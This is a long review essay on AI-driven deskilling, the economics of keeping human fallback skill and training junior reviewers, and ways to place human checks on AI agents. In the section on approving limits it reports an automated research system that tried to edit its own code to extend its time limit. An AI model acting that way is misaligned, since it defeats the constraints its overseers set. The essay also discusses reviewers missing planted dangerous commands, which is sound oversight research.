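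*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve without AI, and the others stayed about the same. However, gains from ordinary experience over three years could mask a moderate loss of skill. A published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that, in the same data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI. The tool may have drawn their attention to trivial growths, in which case examinations could have got worse even though the adenoma detection rate held steady.

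*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study. On balance, the colonoscopy research shows that doctors' performance without AI can drop soon after they start using it, but it doesn't show that experienced doctors have lost a skill.

It may also understate how much skill people lose when they work with agents. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, and so keeps practising. A clerk whose agent reads, matches and schedules the invoices may not see most of them.

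### Pilots, drivers and fact-checkers

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Margondai and colleagues summarise research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that pilots' manual skills remained largely intact, but that their cognitive skills had deteriorated, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. The Polish study, however, cites a 2016 study as evidence that heavy automation has diminished manual flying skills too.

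The cognitive skills matter more for checking. Clerks might all pass a test of processing ten invoices by hand, but that test, which resembles hand-flying, wouldn't show whether they can still work out why an invoice with a plausible amount and a real supplier is wrong. Aviation offers little guidance on prevention either, because the regulator encouraged pilots to practise without measuring the practice, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

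*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers. Those studies are correlational, and people may use satellite navigation more because their sense of direction is already fading.

For office work, the measured evidence comes mostly from students and members of the public. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people verified claims over several weeks. AI improved their accuracy immediately, but their accuracy before getting help showed no detectable improvement from session to session, and their accuracy on new claims just after using AI declined over the weeks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested help from a simulated AI on logic puzzles did worse than others once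 the help was gone. This may be partly because weaker solvers ask for help more often. Neither study shows how AI help affects experienced office workers, such as someone with fifteen years in accounts payable.

### What workers say about themselves

Some trained workers report losing skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes radiation oncology staff who use AI to plan cancer treatment. One said "I've gotten slower without it", and several others agreed. A physicist who checked the AI's work reported sometimes doubting their own judgement when it differed from the AI's. That loss of confidence could be as damaging as a loss of skill, because a reviewer who sees an error but defers to the AI lets it through. The researchers also had a couple of staff members make a plan from scratch in a workshop, but the exercise was informal and did not compare the plan with their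 earlier work.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models and then gave interviews. Diaries like these can show how much people miss the tool, but they can't distinguish someone who has forgotten how to write a report from someone who is merely annoyed at having to write one. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already observe deskilling, but managers' impressions are even less direct evidence of lost skill.

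People can probably tell when they have become slower, but they are much less likely to know that they miss more errors, because they are unaware of the ones they miss. Self-reports are therefore least reliable on error detection, the skill that matters most for review, and could overstate or understate its decline.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

Relying on a tool does not always erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people whose minds are still sharp may also be more likely to use technology. They leave open whether generative AI will turn out differently. It might, because a calculator takes over only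 the arithmetic, while generative AI can take over the reasoning as well.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call the benign version skill reallocation. If the tool reliably spots growths, the doctor can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. In their view this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs for when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

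The comparison with calculators is limited because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so nobody has to check it by hand. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, someone has to be able to recognise those errors. In the accounts department, the clerks can safely forget the account codes, which the system can look up, but they need to remember that a certain supplier never bills before delivery. That knowledge may be the only reason to question an invoice that matches its order.

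### What a firm pays to keep a fallback

If fallback skill is valuable, a firm might accept lower output to preserve it. Singh and colleagues model this decision over two periods. A worker can complete a certain share of the workload correctly without help, and the AI can complete a larger share when it functions. The firm chooses engagement, meaning how much of the work it routes through the worker. More engagement lowers output now, because the AI is better at the job, but preserves or builds the worker's skill for later.

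They separate two kinds of AI progress. Capability is how good the AI's output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works. An agent that handles every standard invoice perfectly but stops whenever a supplier changes the format is capable but unreliable.

A simplified example shows why the firm may let the clerk's skill decline. Suppose the AI gets 90% of the workload right and functions 95% of the time, while a clerk gets 60% right. Routing a fifth of the work through the clerk lowers output by 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points while the AI functions, or 5.7 points on average. Suppose this practice keeps the clerk's skill at 60% when it would otherwise fall to 40%. The firm then gains 20 points during the 5% of the time when the AI is down, or 1 point per period on average. The benefit would have to last about six periods to make up for the lost output. The answer would change if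 a failure did unusual damage. It would also change if the clerk caught errors while the AI seemed to be working, so a firm that counts only the takeovers will undervalue the clerk.

When workers can't leave, the firm in the model engages its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and an hour of practice gives them the largest gain in fallback skill.

When workers can move to another employer and firms can't compete on pay, for instance because salary bands fix it, a firm can attract workers by offering practice that builds more valuable skills. This appeals most to skilled workers, because additional skill is worth most to them in the labour market. The firm also loses less when they practise, only 1.9 points in the example above for a clerk who gets 80% right. It may therefore switch from keeping its weakest people in practice to keeping its strongest. Its weaker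 reviewers would then go on approving the agent's work while their skill declines.

Mobility can also reduce practice overall. A firm doesn't get the full return on training workers who later join its competitors, and Singh and colleagues show that engagement falls when workers respond only weakly to differences in what a job teaches them. One firm may even invest in skill while an identical firm hires the workers the first one trained.

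In Singh and colleagues' model, greater AI capability makes a firm offer more practice when workers are mobile, because people learn from the gap between their own performance and the AI's. Greater reliability can increase or reduce practice. The firm needs its fallback less often, but people learn best with a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so practice can peak at a moderate level of reliability. Singh and colleagues have not tested whether firms behave this way.

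### When a well-informed manager accepts the loss

It is tempting to think that managers would stop if they understood what they were losing. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that they might not. A decision-maker in their model knows exactly how AI use erodes skill and chooses how much of the work to give to it. In the simplest case, AI adds as much to a novice's output as to an expert's. With full skill set to 1 and the paper's illustrative values for the other constants,

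output = skill + B × u − u²

long-run skill = 1 − u

where u is the share of work given to AI and B is the boost it provides. The u² term reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards its long-run level at a rate κ, and the decision-maker discounts future output at a rate δ. A higher δ means more impatience.

The manager knowingly accepts a long-run loss when

κ / (δ + κ) < B ≤ (2δ + κ) / (δ + κ)

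Below this range AI isn't worth using, and above it the boost more than makes up for the lost skill. With κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 a year, the range runs from 0.75 to 1.25. With δ = 0.5, it widens to between 0.375 and 1.625. The table shows both cases for B = 1, where output without AI is always 1.

| | Patient manager (δ = 0.1) | Impatient manager (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to AI | 12.5% | 31% |
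| Output at first | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Time until output is back to 1 | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Value to a patient worker (10 without AI) | 10.2 | 9.8 |

The patient manager gets nearly seven good years followed by a slight permanent loss, and reasonably considers that worthwhile, as would an equally patient worker. But the impatient manager's choice leaves that worker worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. The trap can arise because the manager's horizon is shorter than the worker's, for example when the firm judges the manager on quarterly results. It can also arise because the manager ignores some of the skill's value to the worker, such as the chance of a better job elsewhere.

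The result depends heavily on how quickly skill disappears. In the model, an expert who gives half of the work to AI eventually loses half of their skill, and neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study suggests a loss that large. The model also keeps the boost B constant. If AI improves enough during the seven good years, output may never fall below its old level. The expert's skill would still decline, so the firm would do well only until it needed someone to take over from the AI.

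### How much work keeps a skill steady

Bauer asks how much of the work people have to do to stop their skill from declining. Let h be the share of work in which people are engaged, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people learn from a failure, and γ the rate at which they lose skill on the work they don't do. One way to reach Bauer's threshold is to set the gain equal to the loss:

h × φ × π = (1 − h) × γ

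which gives

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

With γ = 0.1 and φ = 1, people must do 50% of the work if the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% if it fails only 1% of the time. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox because a better AI seems to require more human work.

This result follows from the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. That is plausible for a reviewer who reads the agent's finished work, since checking a correct invoice teaches very little. It is much less plausible for somebody who processes the invoice from scratch, because that person has to find the purchase order and work out the right account whether or not the agent would have made a mistake. The next table shows how the threshold changes if people also learn from ordinary cases (the last two columns extend Bauer's formula).

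| AI failure rate | Only failures teach | Other cases teach a tenth as much | All cases teach equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 9% |

If workers learn equally from every case, the AI's reliability has no effect. If they learn even a little from ordinary cases, the threshold doesn't rise much above half. So the paradox is a good reason not to rely on review to maintain skill, but it doesn't strongly support the claim that people must do nearly everything themselves.

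The rate of loss matters as well. Bauer's own estimates are 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, and 75% for software, with a failure rate of 30%. These require γ to be about as large as φ, ten times the ratio in the example above. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted rates of skill loss to data from four fields and found that they differ by a factor of about 25. Pilots' motor skills fade slowly and knowledge for exams fades quickly. If γ were 25 times smaller than in the example, the threshold at a 1% failure rate would drop from 91% to 29%, even if only failures taught people anything. (One of the four fits uses the Polish colonoscopy results, so it inherits their problems.)

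Together, Bauer's formula and the model of Singh and colleagues imply that as failures become rarer, people may need more practice while their firm has less reason to pay for it.

### Skill kept or skill lost

In Bauer's formula, somebody sets the share of human work. In practice, people often decide case by case, and they delegate more when the AI seems to be doing better than they are. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this feedback. In the model, a person's skill grows with the work they do themselves and decays with the work they delegate. They delegate more when the AI outperforms them and less when they outperform it.

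This system has two stable outcomes. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other, the person has lost the skill and delegates everything. The outcome depends on where they start. For someone who begins exactly as good as the AI, the tipping point is

share delegated = (1 − AI skill) / (1 − AI skill + Δ × AI skill)

where Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning. With Δ = 2, the paper's default, and an AI skill of 0.5, the tipping point is one-third.

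In a hypothetical example, two reviewers start with a skill of 0.5, and one delegates 30% of the work to the AI while the other delegates 36%. The first improves slightly, notices that their work is now better than the AI's, and delegates less, which improves their skill further. The second gets slightly worse, sees the AI doing better, and delegates more. This small difference in how much they delegate eventually makes the first reviewer an expert and leaves the second unable to do the job.

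If an employer fixed their shares at 30% and 36%, the same model would take them to skills of 0.54 and 0.47. Each fixed share has only one stable outcome, which a person would reach even if they had started out better or worse. The danger in the model therefore comes from letting reliance follow performance, which looks sensible at every step.

A better AI makes workers more likely to lose the skill. At an AI skill of 0.8, an equally skilled worker moves towards losing it if they delegate more than 11% of their work. A better AI also looks beneficial for longer, so the warning comes later.

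Huang and Vishnoi don't present the model as calibrated to real people, who won't end up at exactly zero or full skill. Its good outcome also requires that a person who practises eventually becomes better than the AI, which is no longer realistic for many tasks. But a reviewer only needs to be better than the agent on the cases it gets wrong, not on average. Someone who compares only average results will delegate those cases along with the rest.

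Lambiotte extends this idea to a population in which people copy their more successful peers. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, experts switch to AI once AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. They don't switch back when its value drops below 1 again, because by then their unaided work is worth much less. In one example, the value has to fall below 0.32 before a few people who give up AI can regain enough skill for others to follow them. A period of low AI prices could therefore leave a whole profession dependent on AI even after prices rise again.

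If people relearn twice as fast, they start to return at 0.49. How fast they lost the skill doesn't affect this threshold. How fast people recover may therefore matter more than how fast they decline for a company that may one day have to work without its agent, but there is hardly any evidence on recovery. The experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 27.2% of examinations after the AI was removed, which is consistent with either a quick recovery or no loss of skill. But they had used the tool for only months and had never stopped doing colonoscopies.

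## Where future reviewers will get their training

A clerk who joins the accounts department after the agent arrives may never acquire the skill that a clerk with fifteen years' experience stands to lose. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use the term never-skilling for this in medical training. They cite the case of a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain its reasoning.

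Junior clerks match invoices to orders because the company needs the invoices matched. After several years, some of them can also tell when an invoice is wrong even though it matches the order. The company gets this skill without a training budget, and a manager can easily overlook it. As Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out, a memo that a junior analyst writes with a lot of AI help can look the same as one that another analyst writes unaided, so the unaided analyst just seems slower. The difference may appear ten years later, when only the unaided analyst can spot a weak argument in somebody else's draft.

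When a company automates entry-level work, it also stops training the people who could later verify what its agents do. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the missing junior loop.

### Who pays for the training

Suppose a trainee costs the accounts department $60,000 a year in wages and colleagues' time, and does work that would otherwise cost $55,000 a year. Three years of training then cost the company a net $15,000. If the trained reviewer is worth $20,000 a year more than their salary, the company gets its money back in nine months. If an agent could do the trainee's work for $5,000 a year, the same training would cost a net $165,000, and the reviewer would have to stay for more than eight years to repay it.

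Few employers can count on eight years. The economist Gary Becker explained that firms underinvest in skills that are useful elsewhere because, once a worker has them, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer a higher salary. Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, describes how professional firms got around this. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so the associate's work paid for the training as it happened. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate brings in much less revenue to cover that cost.

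Most trainees have too little savings to pay for their training in cash, and a bank that lends them the money can't repossess what they have learned if they don't repay it.

Becker's argument is weaker for knowledge that is useful only inside one company. No rival will pay extra for a clerk who knows that a certain supplier never bills before delivery, so the company can teach that without much fear of losing its investment. Underinvestment should be worst in portable skills such as accounting, contract law and programming. A firm can hire people who already have these skills only while other firms are still training them.

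The usual remedies spread the cost of training. Garicano mentions a Singapore scheme that refunds up to 90% of wage costs for certain training, and suggests that competitors could fund training jointly. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) says apprentices could also agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, though this moves the cost onto them.

### Learning a new tool with and without AI

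All this assumes that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

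The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 points on a scale of 100 (the paper gives 17%). They weren't clearly faster either. The Decoder reports averages of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total composing questions, which cancelled out the time the assistant saved them.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are the closest to a reviewer's job because they ask people to find and diagnose errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, but it fits the idea that people learn to recognise mistakes by making them.

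Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
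| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers without AI averaged about 65%, so the people in the last three rows learned roughly as much or more. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been people who would have learned the library anyway. The people in the third row, who kept asking the assistant to check their work, took longest and learned least, which is a warning about AI review as a teaching method.

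The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show what participants would remember a month later or how good they would become at reviewing. More than half of them had at least seven years' coding experience, so the study tested how people learn one new tool rather than how they learn to program. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but they plausibly expect them to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent's user has less to ask and think about.

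Whether AI harms learning also depends on the tool's design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two assistants for high-school mathematics, an ordinary chatbot and a tutor that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of answers. Both improved students' practice work. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot did 17% worse than students who had used neither, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as students who had used neither. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but better practice scores didn't lead to better exam results.

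### Are companies hiring fewer juniors?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

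Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help with tasks they still do themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these are descriptive facts and not estimates of AI's effect. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, remote work may have made juniors harder to train, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for some of these explanations:

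| Adjusted for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates appear to explain almost nothing, but the measure of sensitivity to them dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices.

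Overhiring explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which leaves about 17 that overhiring doesn't explain. The pattern also remains in data that exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

The effect of education is the hardest to separate from that of AI. No occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% college graduates, so a general slump in graduate hiring would look much like an effect of AI. But AI may replace exactly what people learn in college, and adjusting for education would then remove some of the effect the researchers are looking for. The 9-point and 18-point estimates are therefore best treated as a range.

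The payroll firm's clients may not be typical either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in their records but only 2.2 in a large Census Bureau survey, where it could have been zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points), the industries where many future reviewers would start.

Other researchers find smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard titled their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports the OECD's conclusion that language models' role in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". It also cites mixed job-market figures. In May 2026, entry-level postings on Indeed were 7.5% lower than a year earlier and senior postings were 14.7% higher,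 but a spring survey of US employers found that they planned to hire 5.6% more graduates.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job postings from 280,000 firms. According to Brookings, junior hiring fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI relative to those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so the adopters may have been planning to cut junior hiring anyway. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that young people are finding it harder to enter office jobs exposed to AI, but much weaker on how much of that is due to AI.

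### Fewer jobs and less learning

Payroll records don't show whether anyone is learning. A company that hires half as many trainees but gives them difficult invoices to investigate may produce more good reviewers than one that hires as many as before and has them approve the agent's work all day.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows how learning can decline even if every junior keeps a job. In his model, juniors become as skilled as the expert they work for. Suppose six juniors work for an expert with a skill of 10 and four work for one with a skill of 6, which gives the next generation an average skill of 8.4. Automation then lets the better expert manage with three juniors, and the other expert hires the three who are no longer needed. All ten still have jobs and output goes up, but the next generation's average falls to 7.2.

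Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the better expert enough supervision time to take on nine juniors, the average rises to 9.6. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. Reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms are anecdotal.

Garicano and Rayo (2025) argue in *Training in the Age of AI* that whether a firm still profits from training people depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio. This is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

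A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose teaching costs the firm nothing, and apprentices work unpaid but can leave at any time and earn whatever they can produce. An expert produces 1 a year. An apprentice with t years of training left will stay only if their current output is no higher than e^(−rt), where r is the rate at which people discount the future. If training lasts T years, the value of the apprentice's work to the firm is

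value = T × e^(−rT)

This is highest when T = 1/r, or ten years if r is 10%. The firm then does best if it quickly teaches the apprentice enough to produce 1/e (about 37%) of an expert's output and spreads the rest of the training over the ten years. If AI already outperforms someone at that level, the apprentice has to start at a higher level, and the firm has less knowledge left to exchange for work.

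| Starting output needed to beat AI, as a share of an expert's | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 1.8 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 6 months | 0.5 |

Training therefore doesn't end as soon as the ratio falls below e. At a ratio of 2, the firm loses only about 6% of training's value, but as AI approaches the expert's level, almost nothing remains to cover the costs this calculation leaves out. AI can also make experts more productive. If it doubled an expert's output, an apprentice who had to start at 80% of the old level would start at only 40% of the new one, and training would be worth about twice as much to the firm as before AI. Rayo describes this to Kellogg Insight as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

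The number of junior jobs could recover while training gets worse, according to Catrinescu's model, which extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Junior employment reaches its low point in 2027. Juniors with AI then take over some of the seniors' work, and their share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But juniors become experts only by practising on tasks that AI can't do, and these become scarcer. In the main scenario, the firm runs short of seniors in 2032. The dates depend on an assumed rate of AI adoption, so they are illustrations more than forecasts.

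### How AI could train experts sooner

The traditional way of training reviewers is slow and wasteful. A clerk who has processed a thousand routine invoices learns little from the next one. At an error rate of 2% and 4 minutes per invoice, a reviewer needs about 667 hours, or 100 working days, to see 200 wrong invoices, and may not notice all of them. A simulator that mixed those 200 with 200 correct ones could present them in 27 hours and explain each mistake immediately. It could also include a type of fraud that the company sees once in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this synthetic practice and expect it to help people master skills faster and find out sooner what they are good at.

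AI could also give every trainee a private tutor. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom found that students with one-to-one tutoring did about two standard deviations better than students in ordinary classes, which put the average tutored student above roughly 98% of an ordinary class. Few employers could afford a human tutor for each junior, but an AI tutor is cheap and available all day.

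Some workers already appear to benefit. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant made novice and low-skilled customer-service agents 34% more productive, partly by passing on what the best agents did. The agents seem to have learned from it, because they still handled chats faster when the system was down. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills along the way. (The question invites good news, and being able to do something with AI isn't the same as having learned it.)

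Faster training would also ease Becker's problem. In the earlier example, three years of training cost a net $165,000. If simulated practice produced an equally good reviewer in six months, the cost would be $27,500 plus the price of the simulator. The company would recover the $27,500 in under a year and a half.

Brookings objects that good AI tutors are possible but most people don't use them. Students ask for solutions rather than hints, and a chatbot that refused to give solutions would lose them to a competitor. The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* fits this, since people asked for help more often when it cost them less. But the objection applies less to employers, who can choose the training tool and require trainees to use it.

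A simulator, like planted test cases, works only where somebody knows the right answers. It can teach people to spot a duplicate invoice, but not to choose a supplier for a ten-year contract. A reader commenting on Garicano's article noted that the skills that are easiest to train, because they can be clearly defined and graded, are also the ones AI is best at replacing. Simulated practice may therefore work best where companies will soon need few reviewers. It could still get people through the basics sooner, leaving more time for real cases with an experienced colleague.

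Economic theory doesn't settle whether AI will reduce the skill that junior researchers acquire. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who can't learn by doing while using AI. The availability of AI can lead the researcher to choose a quick project over a more valuable long one, but in some cases it leads them to acquire more skill.

### What evidence would settle it, and when

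Finished work doesn't show whether a junior is well trained or dependent on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point about programmers, who can produce the same AI-assisted output whether they use AI to support their practice or to avoid it. Yao linked 10,419 users of a programming practice site to the entrants of two supervised contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and screening out those who used it to avoid practising. Most companies have no equivalent supervised test without AI.

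*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that current experiments testing what people can do without AI are small, while records of how millions of people use AI don't show what they learned.

A group of large employers could fill much of this gap. They could randomly assign new trainees to an ordinary agent or to one that makes them attempt each case first, then test how many errors they catch unaided after six months, two years and five years. If trainees' detection rates typically differ by about 20 percentage points, 63 people in each group, plus extra to allow for people leaving, would give a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect. The employers should also record who worked with which expert, as Ide recommends. They should make sure people follow the rules, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI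 used it anyway.

Such a trial could show within a year or two whether AI speeds up or slows down basic training. Senior judgement takes much longer to develop. Someone who started work when ChatGPT appeared will not have ten years' experience until late 2032, and will have spent the first few years learning with much weaker AI than trainees have in 2026. Brookings expects the full effect on the supply of experts to take fifteen to twenty years to appear.

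Companies might notice a shortage earlier if they have to pay more and more for experienced reviewers. Even then, training new ones would take several years, unless simulated practice had made training much faster or AI had improved so much that companies no longer needed human reviewers.

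## Where to place human checks and how to keep them effective

A company with too few good reviewers has to choose which of an agent's actions they check, while protecting their ability to review. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested few.

### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

The simplest way to save attention is to let the agent do harmless things without asking. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose giving agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only while it does the job, and a person would approve it where appropriate. An agent without much of a track record would also have a cap on the value of its transactions. In the accounts department, the result might look like this:

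| Action | Can the company undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Yes | None |
| Pay $300 to a regular supplier | Usually, through a credit on the next invoice | Audit of a random sample |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | Approval after a phone call to the supplier |
| Pay $45,000 to a new supplier | Perhaps not | Approval before payment |

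After a change of bank details, the next payment will go to the new account. If a fraudster owns that account, the money is probably gone, even though a clerk can change the details back. The company therefore has to consider what each action makes possible later, as well as its immediate effect.

Sorting eases the shortage of reviewers and approval fatigue, and takes little work beyond keeping the list up to date. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it. The best indirect evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, where testers caught more early in a session than late. Fewer prompts may therefore help, but even early in a session, testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

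### Approving limits instead of single actions

A spending limit has to be set only once and keeps working when nobody is paying attention. Passi and Singh distinguish such limits, which make some failures impossible, from guidance, which only tells the agent how to proceed. They describe a test by the company Sakana AI of a system for automating scientific research. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

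So something outside the agent's control, such as the bank or the payment system, has to enforce the limit. A reviewer's decision also needs outside enforcement, because a review can record a rejection and still leave the agent able to go ahead (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

Limits also have to cover totals. An agent capped at $5,000 per payment can still lose $1 million in 200 wrong payments unless the company also caps what the agent can pay each day and to each new supplier.

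Approving a plan suits unusual jobs better than daily runs. The approver must be able to predict what might go wrong, and Passi and Singh warn that writing out every important detail would defeat the purpose of delegating. Setting rules in advance may make people less careful about the actions they are still asked to approve, as it did in Yan's experiment. A company should therefore rely on rules only for the losses they prevent, and not assume that people will check the remaining actions more carefully.

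### Sending people only the cases they improve

Another way to save reviewers' time is to send them only the cases they are more likely to get right than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with online fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true really were.

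If x is the AI's estimate, the AI is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". A case should go to a person when

chance that a person shown x is right > the larger of x and 1 − x

The researchers first measured the left-hand side on 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements. People beat the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. When the AI was more confident than that, they would have done better to accept its answer. When its estimate was 50%, no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time.

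A second experiment, with about 2,000 new participants, compared several arrangements. The times are averages over all statements, with a time of zero for those the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
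| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective referral was the most accurate arrangement and took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything, but it was only 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

People did worse than the AI on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Professionals may err differently. In an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight but were not overconfident in their own. A company should therefore measure where its staff beat its agent instead of copying the 33% and 69% figures.

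Better AI leaves people with less to add. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, replaced GPT-4o. The new model alone gets 86.4% right. If people saw its estimates and decided everything, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Selective referral would send people 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy to 86.7%. (These are predictions from the earlier participants' behaviour. The answer key also has flaws: of 20 apparent errors by the new model that the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.)

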